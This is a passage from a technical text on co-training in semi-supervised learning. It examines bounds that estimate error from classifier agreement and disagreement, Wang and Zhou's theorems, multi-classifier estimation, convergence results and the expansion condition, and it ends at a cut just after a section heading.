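Now suppose two classifiers are both wrong on the same 10% of examples and right on the rest. They never disagree, so r = 0 and the formula gives an error rate of zero, even though the true rate is 10%. More unlabelled data would only shrink the sampling term and make the wrong answer look more certain.

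The simpler form of the bound can fail well before the overlap is complete. On a two-class task, d = e1 + e2 − 2s, so disagreement is at least e1 only if the shared error s is at most half of e2. This is the same limit of one half that Abney's weaker assumption imposes within each class. For two learners that are each wrong on 10% of examples, the figures are:

| Share of each learner's mistakes that the other also makes | Disagreement | Is the true error within the simple bound? |
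|---|---|---|
| 10% (what chance would produce) | 18% | yes |
| 50% | 10% | just |
| 80% | 4% | no |
| 100% | 0% | no |

Held-out clean labels can indicate which row applies. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that the same identity gives the shared error once the error rates are known, without assuming independence.

Diakonikolas and colleagues assume λ-weak dependence, which is weaker than conditional independence. Within a class, every combination of the two views must occur at least λ times as often as it would if the views were independent. Conditional independence is the case λ = 1. For example, two learners that are each wrong on 10% of a class would disagree on 18% of it under independence, so they must disagree on at least 9% of it when λ = 0.5. When the learners share every mistake, λ is zero, because no example combines a view that one learner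 gets wrong with a view that the other gets right.

Diakonikolas and colleagues restate a result by Blum and Mansour for two-class tasks. If two rules disagree on less than a fraction ε of examples, the pair is within 4ε/λ of one of the following: the true rule, its exact reverse, "always positive" or "always negative". With ε = 0.01, this bound is 8% when λ is 0.5, but 40% when λ is 0.1. Diakonikolas and colleagues expect λ to be very small in practice, and it can't be measured from agreement on unlabelled data. Their algorithm has a person label the examples on which the two rules differ, since at least one rule is wrong on each of them.

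### Agreement after the learners have trained each other

Co-training pushes learners towards this failure. Leskes, in *The Value of Agreement* (2005), points out that by the last round of Blum and Mitchell's algorithm, both learners are being fitted to the same set of pseudo-labels. They are therefore very likely to agree on an example, but the label they agree on may be wrong. In the round worked through earlier, the two learners ended up sharing all their remaining mistakes.

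If the views were exactly conditionally independent, training the two rules on each other's labels would not make their agreement weaker evidence of accuracy. The theorem covers every pair of rules, including pairs that have trained each other, because the page rule can't learn to copy mistakes that its own features don't help predict. In real data, each view's features do help predict the other rule's mistakes, and learners that use the same features share all of that information. Each exchange then trains a learner to match its teacher's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so later agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement before the first exchange.

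Wang and Zhou's 2007 experiments allow a rough check of the simple bound. For the runs with the fewest clean labels, the table shows the larger of the two learners' error rates divided by their disagreement rate. The bound fails where this ratio exceeds 1.

| Data set | Before co-training | After co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Course pages | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Mushrooms | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Chess endgames | 1.3 | 1.7 |
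| Tic-tac-toe | 2.2 | 5.0 |

The simple bound failed on all four data sets even before the first exchange, though only slightly on the course pages and the chess data. Co-training made it much less reliable on the mushroom and tic-tac-toe data. The bound became valid only on the course pages, the one data set with two natural views.

A practitioner who wants to use agreement as evidence should therefore measure it before the first exchange, on unlabelled examples that neither learner will train on. Measuring it again later on the same examples at least avoids counting agreement that comes from memorising the same pseudo-labels. Wang and Zhou's bound on error over rounds uses later disagreement for a different purpose.

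### Using agreement to narrow the choice of rules

Recent theory often keeps the original co-training assumptions. *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training* (2025) proves that expected error shrinks geometrically, down to a minimum, as two learners exchange pseudo-labels. The proof relies on "standard co-training assumptions". Xu and colleagues list these as the assumptions that each view is sufficient for classification, that the views agree on the right label, and that they are conditionally independent.

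Leskes avoids assuming conditional independence by using agreement only to narrow the set of candidate rules. Each learner has its own family of rules and chooses only among those that, on the unlabelled data, have a near match in every other learner's family. The error bound starts from the share of clean labels that a classifier gets wrong or only barely right. It then adds a penalty for the variety of rules still available, which is the only part of the bound that agreement lowers.

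In the earlier example of the customs official, 55 searches were enough with 1,000 candidate rules and no label noise. If requiring agreement with a colleague had left only 50 candidates, including the correct one, 40 searches would have been enough. The reduction is modest because the number of searches needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules.

Requiring agreement helps only if every learner's family of rules contains a good one and the families differ. Two copies of the same learner gain nothing, because every rule agrees with its copy and none is ruled out. If two classifiers share all their mistakes, their agreement alone can't bring the error estimate to zero, since the estimate still depends on the clean labels. Leskes used this idea in an algorithm that penalises both mistakes on clean labels and disagreement on unlabelled examples. On a web classification task, it reduced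 the number of labelled examples needed by up to 40%.

Sridharan and Kakade's 2008 assumption leads to a similar use of agreement. As *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) explains, they assume that once one view is known, the other adds little information about the class. Good rules on the two views must then nearly agree, so a learner can discard any rule that doesn't nearly agree with some rule on the other view. But learners can still be wrong on the same examples when their views satisfy this assumption, so the assumption isn't enough to estimate error from agreement.

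### Three or more classifiers

With three classifiers on a two-class task, agreement can give the error rates themselves. Platanios and colleagues show this for classifiers whose mistakes are independent and whose error rates are below one half. If a12 is the rate at which classifiers 1 and 2 agree, then

2·a12 − 1 = (1 − 2e1)(1 − 2e2),

and the other two pairs give equations of the same form. Three equations are enough to find three unknown error rates:

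(1 − 2e1)² = (2·a12 − 1)(2·a13 − 1) / (2·a23 − 1).

For example, agreement rates of 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62 give (0.48 × 0.32)/0.24 = 0.64, so 1 − 2e1 is 0.8 and e1 is 0.1. The other two error rates are 0.2 and 0.3. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent over all the data. Independence within each class isn't enough if all the classifiers make more mistakes on the same class, because their mistakes then tend to coincide.

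If the classifiers' mistakes aren't assumed to be independent, agreement rates alone can't determine the error rates. Four classifiers have 15 error rates, one for each classifier and one for each group that could be wrong together, but only 11 agreement rates. Platanios and colleagues' relaxed method selects the solution that fits the agreement rates and keeps the mistakes as close to independent as possible.

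Both methods were tested on NELL's noun-phrase classifiers, and the relaxed method was also tested on brain scans of people reading a novel. For the scans, each classifier predicted which of two passages a person was reading. The estimated error rates were compared with true error rates calculated from clean labels.

| Data | Method | Classifiers | Average gap between estimated and true error rates |
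|---|---|---|---|
| NELL, about 20,000 phrases per category | independent mistakes | 3 | 2.8 points |
| NELL, same phrases | relaxed | 4 | 0.5 |
| NELL, 50 phrases per category | relaxed | 4 | 0.8 |
| Brain scans | relaxed | 8 | 4.4 |
| Brain scans | relaxed | 4 | 11.0 |

A gap of 2.8 points is large for NELL, where every classifier's error rate was below 10% in some categories. The independent method also produced some impossible results, such as error rates below 0 or above one half. NELL's designers had tried to make its classifiers err independently, yet pairs of them made the same mistake about nine times as often as they would by chance. The relaxed method still ranked the four classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. Its results on the brain scans were much less accurate, especially with only four classifiers.

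The relaxed method can still miss shared mistakes entirely. Suppose that three classifiers are all wrong on the same 10% of examples, and that each is also wrong on a random 10% of the rest, so each has a true error rate of 19%. Every pair agrees on 83.8% of examples. Three classifiers with independent mistakes and error rates of 8.9% would produce the same agreement rates, so both methods would estimate 8.9%. If the classifiers made only the shared mistakes, both methods would estimate zero.

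Detecting shared mistakes requires information beyond the agreement rates. In a 2017 paper, Platanios and colleagues add logical constraints between categories, such as that nothing can be both a city and a person. If the classifiers' answers break a constraint, at least one answer must be wrong, even when all the classifiers for each category agree. The method assumes that the constraints are true and that agreement makes an answer more likely to be correct. It can detect a shared mistake only if the mistake breaks a constraint. If every classifier puts "internet cookies" only under baked goods, the answers break no constraint and the method misses the mistake.

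## Bounding the error over rounds from disagreement

Wang and Zhou bound the error in terms of how often a student disagrees with its earlier teachers after training on their labels. Their bounds don't require two views or independent mistakes. As in the derivation of the copying threshold, the learners exchange u randomly chosen pseudo-labels a round, and each student picks the rule that contradicts the fewest labels from N candidates. Wang and Zhou also assume that both learners' candidates include the true rule.

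### The one-round bound

Let a0 be the teacher's starting error rate and b0 the student's. After retraining on l clean labels and u pseudo-labels, the student disagrees with the teacher on a fraction d of examples. The 2007 paper by Wang and Zhou bounds the retrained student's error rate by

b1 = (l·b0 + u·a0 − u·d) / l,

or by zero if this is negative. The bound is below b0 whenever d is greater than a0. The paper's main message follows from this: a student improves when it disagrees with its teacher more often than the teacher is wrong.

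This bound subtracts disagreement, whereas the additive worst case counts every disagreement as a possible new mistake. The sign is negative because each disagreement here also means that the student contradicts one of its own training labels. A student with error rate b contradicts l·b clean labels and u·d pseudo-labels on average, while the true rule contradicts only the teacher's mistakes, about u·a0. If b is above b1, the student contradicts at least l·b0 more labels than the true rule, so training is unlikely to choose it.

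How unlikely depends on chance variation in the labels, and the 2007 proof handles this with a side condition that is very hard to meet. If M = u·a0 is the expected number of wrong pseudo-labels, the condition is

l·b0 ≤ e·(M!)^(1/M) − M,

where e is the base of natural logarithms. For large M, the right side is about half the logarithm of 2πM, so it grows extremely slowly. With 100 clean labels, 100 pseudo-labels and both error rates at 0.2, the left side is 20 and the right side about 2.6.

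Wang and Zhou expected the condition to hold because clean labels are usually few. But the theorem also requires l·b0 to be at least ln(N/δ). With 1,000 candidate rules, δ = 0.05 and a teacher error of 0.2, both requirements hold only if there are more than 300 million pseudo-labels. If the student also starts with an error of 0.2, about 50 clean labels are enough to meet the second requirement. With so many pseudo-labels per clean label, a student that can represent the teacher's rule copies it, so the bound isn't useful in the cases the proof covers.

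### The bound over several rounds

Wang and Zhou's 2017 theorem replaces this condition with a more cautious sample size and covers any number of rounds. After i rounds, the student has l clean labels and i·u pseudo-labels, u from each earlier version of its teacher. Let ak be the error rate of the teacher after k rounds, and dk the rate at which the current student disagrees with that version. The theorem adds up the differences:

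Θ = (d0 − a0) + (d1 − a1) + … + (di−1 − ai−1).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the student's error rate is then at most

b0·√(1 + i·u/l) − (u/l)·Θ.

This bound is below b0 if Θ exceeds i·b0/2, that is, if the student's average disagreement with its past teachers exceeds their average error rate plus half its own starting error. A matching sum, Δ, gives the bound for the other learner. The number of clean labels, l, must satisfy Angluin and Laird's condition for noise-free data, l ≥ (2/b0²) × ln(2N/δ).

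The proof compares a bad candidate rule with the true one:

1. The true rule contradicts a pseudo-label only where the teacher that supplied it was wrong. Its expected total is u·(a0 + a1 + … + ai−1).
2. A rule with error rate b contradicts l·b clean labels on average, plus u·dk of the labels from each teacher. It therefore contradicts l·b + u·Θ more labels than the true rule.
3. If b is above the bound, this difference is more than b0·√(l·n), where n = l + i·u is the size of the training set.
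4. For training to prefer the bad rule, chance must close that gap. Either the true rule's count is at least half the gap above its average, or the bad rule's count is at least half the gap below its own.
5. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a count over n labels strays this far in one direction is at most exp(−l·b0²/2). The size of the training set cancels out, and the condition on l makes this probability at most δ/(2N). Adding it up over all the candidate rules gives a total below δ.

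The square root in the bound comes from step 5. Chance variation in a count grows with the square root of the number of labels, so the true rule's lead must grow at the same rate, or chance becomes more likely to erase it.

The proof treats all the labels as independent, although later teachers depend on earlier data. The result still holds because each new batch is drawn at random after its teacher is fixed. Azuma's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's that allows this kind of dependence, gives the same probability bound.

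### A worked case

For one round with 100 clean labels, 100 pseudo-labels and both error rates at 0.2, the bound is 0.2 × √2 − (d − 0.2), or about 0.483 − d. The triangle inequality also implies that the student's error is at least its disagreement with the teacher minus the teacher's error.

| Disagreement after retraining | Upper bound on the student's error | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.283 | 0 |
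| 0.25 | 0.233 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.183 | 0.10 |
| 0.34 | 0.143 | 0.14 |

At a disagreement of 0.34, the two limits nearly determine the student's error. The 2007 formula would give 0.06, which is impossible because it is below the lower limit. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since its side condition fails here, but it shows that the formula is unreliable when that condition doesn't hold.

Strictly, 100 clean labels are too few for the 2017 theorem as well, because at an error rate of 0.2 it requires at least 50 × ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of candidate rules. But the bound depends only on the ratio of pseudo-labels to clean labels, so 1,000 of each give the same figures. With δ = 0.05, 1,000 clean labels are enough for about 12 million candidate rules.

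The outcome in the last row is also very unusual. With 1,000 labels of each kind, a student with an error rate of 0.14 and a disagreement of 0.34 would contradict 480 of the 2,000 labels on average, while the true rule would contradict 200. Training would choose that student only if the sample were, by chance, strongly skewed in its favour. The theorem has to allow for this because one of millions of candidates may fit the sample unusually well.

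### What the bound becomes in terms of shared error

The identity d = e1 + e2 − 2s shows what Θ measures. If the current student has error rate b and shares a fraction sk of examples as mistakes with the teacher of round k, then

dk − ak = b − 2sk.

The teacher's error cancels, so the difference is positive when the teacher shares fewer than half of the student's remaining mistakes. The 2007 claim about disagreement is therefore a condition on how many mistakes the teacher and student share.

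Let R = i·u/l be the number of pseudo-labels per clean label, and let s be the student's shared error averaged over its past teachers. Then Θ = i(b − 2s), and the theorem states that

b ≤ b0·√(1 + R) − R(b − 2s).

Collecting the terms in b and dividing by 1 + R gives

b ≤ b0/√(1 + R) + 2s·R/(1 + R).

If the student shares no mistakes with its teachers, the second term is zero. The first term is the error that the same theory would guarantee for l + i·u clean labels, because the guaranteed error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. Pseudo-labels then reduce the guaranteed error as much as clean labels would, even though some are wrong. Adding three pseudo-labels per clean label, for example, halves it.

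With unlimited pseudo-labels, the first term disappears and the student's error is at most 2s. If s is 0.03, the error is at most 0.06. More labels remove the mistakes caused by a small sample, but not the shared error.

A fixed value of s hides how the two terms interact, since s can't be larger than b. Let q be the share of the student's mistakes that a past teacher also makes, on average, so that s = q·b. The bound becomes

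b ≤ b0·√(1 + R) / (1 + R(1 − 2q)).

For a starting error of 0.2, the results are:

| Share of the student's mistakes that the teachers also make, q | R = 1 | R = 10 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.66 | none |
| 75% | 0.57 | none | none |

Two earlier results reappear in this formula. If the teacher errs at random with rate η, its mistakes also cover a fraction η of the student's mistakes, so q = η. For large R, the guaranteed error is then b0/((1 − 2η)√R), which contains the square root of Angluin and Laird's factor (1 − 2η)². When q is above one half, the bound disappears once R(2q − 1) reaches 1. This is the copying threshold for a region where the teacher is wrong a fraction q of the time, the point at which the wrong rule starts to fit the labels as well as the true one.

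In a real loop, q usually rises from round to round. Training removes scattered mistakes first, so the teachers share a growing fraction of the mistakes that remain. A student may therefore start in an upper row of the table and end in a lower one.

### Large gains that the condition misses

If a student stops making errors, it disagrees with its teacher exactly where the teacher is wrong, so d = a0 and Θ is zero after one round. The theorem's condition then fails, and the theorem's bound is higher than the student's starting error.

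The condition also fails in the earlier worked round, where a student with 100 clean labels and 400 pseudo-labels reached an error rate of 0.1 and its teacher's error rate was 0.2. The two disagreed on 10% of the examples. If the student had started with an error rate of 0.2, the theorem would have given a bound of 0.85.

The stated condition can hold only early in a loop. The average of dk − ak is b − 2s, so it can't exceed the student's error b. Combined with the bound, this means the average can't exceed b0/√(1 + R), except with probability δ. The condition requires the average to exceed b0/2, so R must be below 3. In a loop that starts with 12 clean labels and gives each student 4 pseudo-labels per round, R reaches 3 in the ninth round. The bound can still show an improvement after that, but only within a narrow and shrinking range of disagreement.

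The condition on initial disagreement requires it to exceed the larger error rate plus half the smaller one. None of the 21 settings in Wang and Zhou's 2007 experiments met this condition, yet both learners' error rates fell in 18 of them. In six of these settings, they trained a support vector machine on the text of the course pages together with either a small neural network or naive Bayes.

| Clean labels | Partner | Disagreement at the start | Disagreement needed | Support vector machine's error, start and end |
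|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | neural network | 0.018 | 0.21 | 0.137, 0.123 |
| 12 | naive Bayes | 0.069 | 0.20 | 0.137, 0.097 |
| 36 | neural network | 0.036 | 0.17 | 0.113, 0.099 |
| 36 | naive Bayes | 0.075 | 0.16 | 0.113, 0.087 |
| 60 | neural network | 0.038 | 0.15 | 0.100, 0.087 |
| 60 | naive Bayes | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.100, 0.078 |

The partner that disagreed more was the better teacher each time, which supports the idea that different learners help each other. Naive Bayes also started with a lower error rate than the neural network, so its accuracy could explain some of the difference. This is less likely with 12 clean labels, because the two partners' error rates were close (0.133 and 0.139). The numerical condition itself was not a useful guide.

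These experiments used confident pseudo-labels, while the theorem assumes random ones. They also had far too few clean labels for the theorem to apply. With 12 clean labels, 1,000 candidate rules and δ = 0.05, the sample-size condition would require b0 to be at least 1.3, but b0 is an error rate and cannot exceed 1.

### Measuring the terms of the bound

Θ depends on how often the retrained student disagrees with its teachers, so nobody can compute it before training. Wang and Zhou provide a partial substitute by proving that retraining on a teacher's labels can't increase a student's disagreement with that teacher. The disagreement before the exchange is therefore an upper bound on the disagreement afterwards. If this bound is too low, the condition will fail, but a high enough bound doesn't guarantee that the condition will hold after training.

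The argument for the ceiling has a gap. It shows that the retrained student contradicts no more of the new pseudo-labels than the old student did, then extends this to new examples. But the student has just trained on those labels, so it may match the teacher better on them than on other examples. Disagreement can rise in practice. In the first row of the table above, disagreement between the two current learners rose from 0.018 to 0.043 by round 11, then fell to 0.026. This doesn't refute the theorem, which compares a student with its previous teacher under random selection.

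The theorem also requires the error rate of every past teacher. Wang and Zhou suggest using each round's upper bounds as estimates of the error rates in the next round. This is safe in principle, since overstating a teacher's error only loosens the bound, but the looseness compounds because each overestimate enters all later bounds. If u = l and the starting estimates are 1 percentage point too high, the bound is at least 16 points too high by the fifth round.

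Measuring the teachers' errors on held-out clean labels avoids this, but the bound also magnifies mistakes in those measurements. It multiplies the average of dk − ak by R, so at ten pseudo-labels per clean label, a 2-point error in the average shifts the bound by 20 points. Anyone with enough held-out labels to measure the teachers could also use them to measure the student directly. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why a loop works than for certifying a particular loop.

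### When the true rule is out of reach

The proof depends on comparing the student with a rule that makes no mistakes. If a view lacks the information to identify the class, no such rule is available. Suppose the best candidate has an error rate ν. It contradicts up to l·ν clean labels and up to i·u·ν more pseudo-labels than the true rule would. The same steps then give

b ≤ b0·√(1 + R) + ν(1 + R) − (u/l)·Θ.

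Omitting the new term can make the bound badly wrong. For example, if a student's view limits it to an error rate of 0.10, its teacher has an error rate of 0.05, and they share no mistakes, they disagree on 15% of the examples. With b0 = 0.2 and R = 10, the original formula gives a bound of −0.34 because it counts the student's inability to follow correct labels as useful independence. With the new term, the bound is 0.76, which is correct but too loose to be useful. A bound below the floor from the triangle inequality therefore indicates that the theorem's assumptions don't hold or that one of the measurements is wrong.

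The extra term is smaller when the bound is written in terms of shared error. Dividing by 1 + R turns that term into ν, so with unlimited pseudo-labels the student's error is at most 2s + ν.

Wang and Zhou analyse views with missing information separately. In that method, the learners share one training set and accept a label when either learner gives it by a wide margin. If every unlabelled example gets such a label from at least one view, they prove that each learner's error is at most

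(ν1 + ν2 + d*)/2 + ε,

where ν1 and ν2 are the lowest error rates possible in the two views, d* is how often the two best rules disagree, and ε can be made small with more unlabelled data. Substituting the identity for d* shows that the first part equals the probability that at least one of the two best rules is wrong. If the best rules are wrong on 5% and 10% of examples and share no mistakes, the limit is 15%. That is worse than either view could do alone with enough clean labels. The proof also assumes that a rule close to the best in accuracy gives similar margins on every example, which is a strong requirement.

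### Two special cases

Wang and Zhou also try to show that their condition holds under the older assumptions about co-training. They argue that if the views are conditionally independent and both starting error rates are at most one sixth, the condition holds until each learner's error has fallen to a half or three quarters of its starting value, depending on the starting error rates.

The proof multiplies the learners' overall error rates, so it requires their mistakes to be independent over all the data, not just within each class. Suppose 20% of examples are positive, and each learner misses 80% of them and makes no other mistakes. Each has an error rate of 0.16, within the limit of one sixth. If their mistakes are independent within the positive class, both miss 64% of it, so s, the share of all examples that both get wrong, is 0.128. The condition requires them to disagree on more than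 0.24 of the examples. The proof's formula gives 0.27, but they actually disagree on only 0.064. The result can therefore fail when the learners miss most of a rare class, even if the views are conditionally independent.

The second case uses expansion, meaning that every labelled region is linked to a sizeable unlabelled region of the same class. The learners are never wrong when they are confident, so the proof sets their error rates to zero. It then uses expansion to show that they disagree on some examples, which makes Θ positive. But two classifiers that label every example and make no mistakes can't disagree. The disagreement comes from examples that one learner labels and the other leaves unlabelled, which the original theorem doesn't cover. Putting these values into the bound gives an error rate below zero, and the required number of clean labels, 2/b0² × ln(2N/δ), becomes infinite.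 Expansion can help co-training, but showing this needs a separate argument.

### Guarantees from any amount of disagreement

Disagreement can guarantee improvement under much weaker numerical conditions if the student's family of rules has the right shape. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, prove that, up to a small optimisation error,

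student's loss ≤ teacher's loss − misfit.

The misfit is the student's loss on the teacher's labels after training. If the teacher's average squared error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. Any positive misfit guarantees that the student has a lower error than the teacher, whereas Wang and Zhou's guarantee requires the disagreement to exceed the teacher's error rate.

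The result for squared error, which Charikar and colleagues proved first, has a geometric explanation. Predictors can be treated as points, with squared error as squared distance. The student's candidates form a convex set (the average of any two candidates is also a candidate), and the true rule lies inside it. Training selects the candidate nearest the teacher. At that point, the lines to the teacher and to the true rule meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the truth is then at least the squared distance from the teacher to the student plus the squared distance from the student to the truth.

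In the earlier worked round, the student's error rate was also lower than the teacher's by exactly the rate at which they disagreed, because the student couldn't represent the teacher's scattered mistakes. If the student can represent the teacher exactly, the misfit is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain.

Ordinary classifiers don't form a convex set, because the average of two yes-or-no rules gives "half yes" where they differ. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the result to predicted probabilities and, for classification, to mixtures of several output layers, with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of layers grows. Their training objective reverses the usual divergence, measuring it from the student's probabilities to the teacher's. In their experiments, mixtures of about 100 layers gained roughly as much as the misfit predicted. As in Wang and Zhou's theorem, the true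 rule must be among the candidates. If it isn't, some of the misfit may come from correct labels that the student can't reproduce.

### Whether the loop settles

Co-training often stops improving after some rounds. Wang and Zhou explain this with a convergence theorem, which shows that, with high probability, the classifiers and the disagreement between them change by less than any chosen amount after enough rounds.

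The proof assumes that each learner's training set approaches a limiting distribution and that one of the learner's rules fits this distribution perfectly. Neither the limit nor the perfect fit is guaranteed. Suppose each learner has two candidate rules, A and B, which contradict equally many clean labels. Learner 1 starts with A and learner 2 with B. After one exchange, they have swapped rules. After the second, each training set contains equal numbers of labels from A and B, so no rule fits all of them. If both learners break the tie by returning to their first rule, they can keep swapping indefinitely, unless chance differences between batches disrupt the pattern.

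A loop that never discards labels tends to slow down because each new batch is a smaller share of the training set. With 100 clean labels and 100 new pseudo-labels per round, the hundredth batch makes up only about 1% of the set, so it can rarely change the student much. The error rate can therefore level off whether or not the existing labels are right.

Rodemann, Jansen and Schollmeyer (2024), in *Reciprocal Learning*, prove convergence without assuming a limit exists. They treat one round as a function that takes the current model and training set and returns the next ones. If the function is a contraction, meaning it brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor, repeated rounds lead to a single final state.

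Their conditions exclude the usual co-training loop. The algorithm must remove old examples as it adds new ones, use soft labels, and choose examples either at random or with a penalty that limits how sharply the choice can change. The loss must also be strongly convex, so it has a single minimum. When the current model and training set change, the next training set may change by at most 1/(1 + β/γ) times as much. Here β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If β/γ is 4, this factor is one fifth.

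Even then, the result concerns only stability, and a model trained on its own predictions can be perfectly stable at any error rate. Rodemann and Bailie (2025), in *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data*, point out that the earlier work defines optimality only in terms of training, and that a practitioner can't verify whether pseudo-labels are correct.

They bound the error on new data by the sum of two distances: how far the original clean sample may be from the true distribution, and how far the algorithm can have moved the training data since then. The bounds hold after any number of rounds and rely on checkable properties of the algorithm. But the distances are added even when the pseudo-labels move the data closer to the truth, so the method shares the additive disagreement bound's weakness of not accounting for corrections.

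### A geometric decrease that doesn't follow

The earlier claim that co-training shrinks error geometrically comes from *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift* (Pan and Woodard, 2025). They assume conditionally independent views and state that the larger of the two learners' error rates falls by a constant factor each round, down to a floor. The proof in their appendix doesn't establish this.

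It starts from a bound on each learner's next error rate:

next e1 ≤ (1 − α)e1 + α·e2 + c,

with the same inequality for e2 after swapping the learners. Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much a student learns from its teacher, and c is a constant for errors that can't be removed. If E is the larger of the two current error rates, both right-hand sides are at most

(1 − α)E + α·E + c = E + c.

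This allows the worst error to stay the same or grow. The proof then sets λ = 1 − α and bounds the next worst error by λE + c, dropping the term α·E without justification.

Two learners with equal error rates are enough to expose the problem. If both are wrong on 20% of examples, α is 0.5 and c is zero, the starting inequalities allow both to remain at 20% forever. The conclusion would require them to fall to 10% in one round. With unequal learners and α = 0.3, the largest errors that the inequalities allow are:

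| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Worst error according to the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.160 | at most 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.216 | 0.184 | at most 0.147 |
| 3 | 0.206 | 0.194 | at most 0.103 |

The gap between the learners shrinks geometrically, while their average stays at 0.2. The weaker learner improves and the stronger one gets worse.

The starting inequality also has problems. Pan and Woodard derive it from a lemma that requires the teacher to be more accurate than the student, then apply it in both directions, which would require each learner to be more accurate than the other. They say this requirement follows from one of their assumptions, but that assumption states only that both learners do better than chance.

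The lemma's proof also assumes a very large training sample in which a fraction 1 − α of the labels come from the true distribution. With a fixed number of clean labels, that fraction approaches zero as pseudo-labels accumulate. The proof equates accuracy on this mixture with accuracy on the true labels, even though some of the mixture's labels are the teacher's mistakes.

The paper's plot of falling error doesn't supply the missing proof, because the simulation behind it takes the contraction factor λ as an input. Error may still fall under the paper's assumptions. Blum and Mitchell's theorem shows that, with conditionally independent views and enough unlabelled data, a weakly useful teacher can train an accurate student in a single round. A proof of geometric decrease over many rounds would have to show that each student's error is at most a fixed fraction of the previous worst error. In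 Wang and Zhou's terms, the shared error would have to shrink along with the total, and averaging the two learners' error rates can't show that.

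## Predicting when spreading labels begins to lower accuracy

Co-training can reach any target accuracy over many rounds if each round spreads correct labels to a sizeable new part of the data. Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, proved this for learners that never give a wrong label. They then roughly analyzed how wrong labels spread in the same way, and found a point after which further rounds lower accuracy.

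### Clusters joined by examples

Suppose that course pages fall into 5,000 clusters by page text and 5,000 clusters by link text. Each page belongs to one cluster in each view, so it connects those two clusters. Suppose also that each learner gives every page in a cluster the same label, so once the page-text learner has one positive label in a cluster, it labels the whole cluster positive.

A single clean label then spreads in steps. The page-text learner uses it to label one cluster of pages. Those pages also belong to link-text clusters, which the link-text learner labels in full. Some of the newly labeled pages belong to other page-text clusters, which the page-text learner labels next.

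Under conditional independence, every page-text cluster would share pages with all 5,000 link-text clusters, so one step would reach them all. Balcan and colleagues consider data in which each cluster shares pages with only three clusters in the other view. One cluster then leads to 3, those lead to at most 6 new ones, and those to at most 12. Reaching all 5,000 clusters on the starting side takes at least 12 steps, so the loop needs many rounds instead of the single round in Blum and Mitchell's theorem.

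Labels can also fail to spread. If programming courses and theory courses share no clusters in either view, a correct label on a programming course never reaches a theory course.

### The expansion condition

The expansion coefficient κ measures how far the data are from getting stuck in this way. Considering only positive examples, take any part of the class on which learner 1 might be confident and any part on which learner 2 might be. The positive class expands with coefficient κ if, for every such pair,

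P(exactly one is confident) ≥ κ × min[P(both are confident), P(neither is confident)].

The left side counts the examples on which one learner can teach the other. Suppose both learners are confident on programming courses, which make up 49% of course pages, and neither is confident on theory courses, which make up another 49%. If only one learner is confident on each of the remaining 2%, κ can be at most 2/49, or about 0.04, and it would be zero without those pages.

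Conditional independence is a far more demanding assumption. If each learner were confident on a random 1% of positives, exactly one learner would be confident on 1.98% of positives and both on 0.01%, a ratio of 198 to 1. Even under weak dependence, a single round can cover nearly the whole class.

Views can depend heavily on each other and still expand. In one case from Balcan and colleagues, the first view of a positive example is a random point in a d-dimensional box. The second view is the same point with one randomly chosen coordinate replaced by a new random value. The views share all but one coordinate, yet κ is still at least a constant divided by d.

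The condition is also stricter than necessary for the loop to work, because it covers every pair of confident regions that the learners could produce. A few pairs that don't expand do no harm if the learners are unlikely to produce them.

### What the theorem guarantees

Balcan and colleagues analyse a loop in which both learners train each round on every unlabelled example that at least one of them is confident about, treating it as positive. This is the shared-set design, with fresh labels every round. At the end, the loop labels an example positive if either learner is confident about it, and negative otherwise.

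Let ρ be the share of positives on which at least one learner is confident at the start, and ε the target error rate. With any chosen probability below 1, the loop reaches the target within a number of rounds that is at most a constant times

(1/κ) × [ln(1/ε) + 1/ρ].

The proof follows p, the share of positives on which both learners are confident.

1. While p is no larger than the share on which neither is confident, expansion implies that at least one learner is confident on (1 + κ)p or more.
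2. Both learners retrain on that larger region. If each misses at most a fraction κ/8 of it, both are confident on at least (1 − κ/4)(1 + κ)p, which is at least (1 + κ/2)p when κ is no more than 1.
3. Once p passes one half, the same argument applies to the part still uncovered, which halves in a number of rounds proportional to 1/κ.

The proof supports a tighter bound than the one stated. While p is below one half, it grows by a factor of at least 1 + κ/16 each round, so the number of rounds depends on the logarithm of 1/ρ. With κ = 0.1, reaching half the positives takes at most about 630 rounds from a start of 1%, and at most about 1,000 from a start of 0.1%. In the stated formula, the same drop in the starting share multiplies the second term by ten.

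Each learner must miss at most a fraction κε/8 of the examples it trains on, which is 1 in 8,000 when κ = 0.1 and the target error is 1%. The learners must also never be confident but wrong. Balcan and colleagues ensure this by requiring learners that can learn from positive examples alone.

Suppose course pages mention "homework" between 5 and 10 times and other pages mention it fewer or more times. If its labels are correct, a learner that accepts the smallest range containing all its positive examples can only err by leaving out some course pages. A single wrong positive label on a page with no mentions stretches the range down to zero. The learner then confidently labels every page with 0 to 4 mentions as a course page and passes those labels on in the next round. The loop has no negative labels that could contradict them.

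In return, only the positive class has to expand. This suits tasks where the positives are documents on one topic and the negatives are everything else.

### When wrong labels spread too

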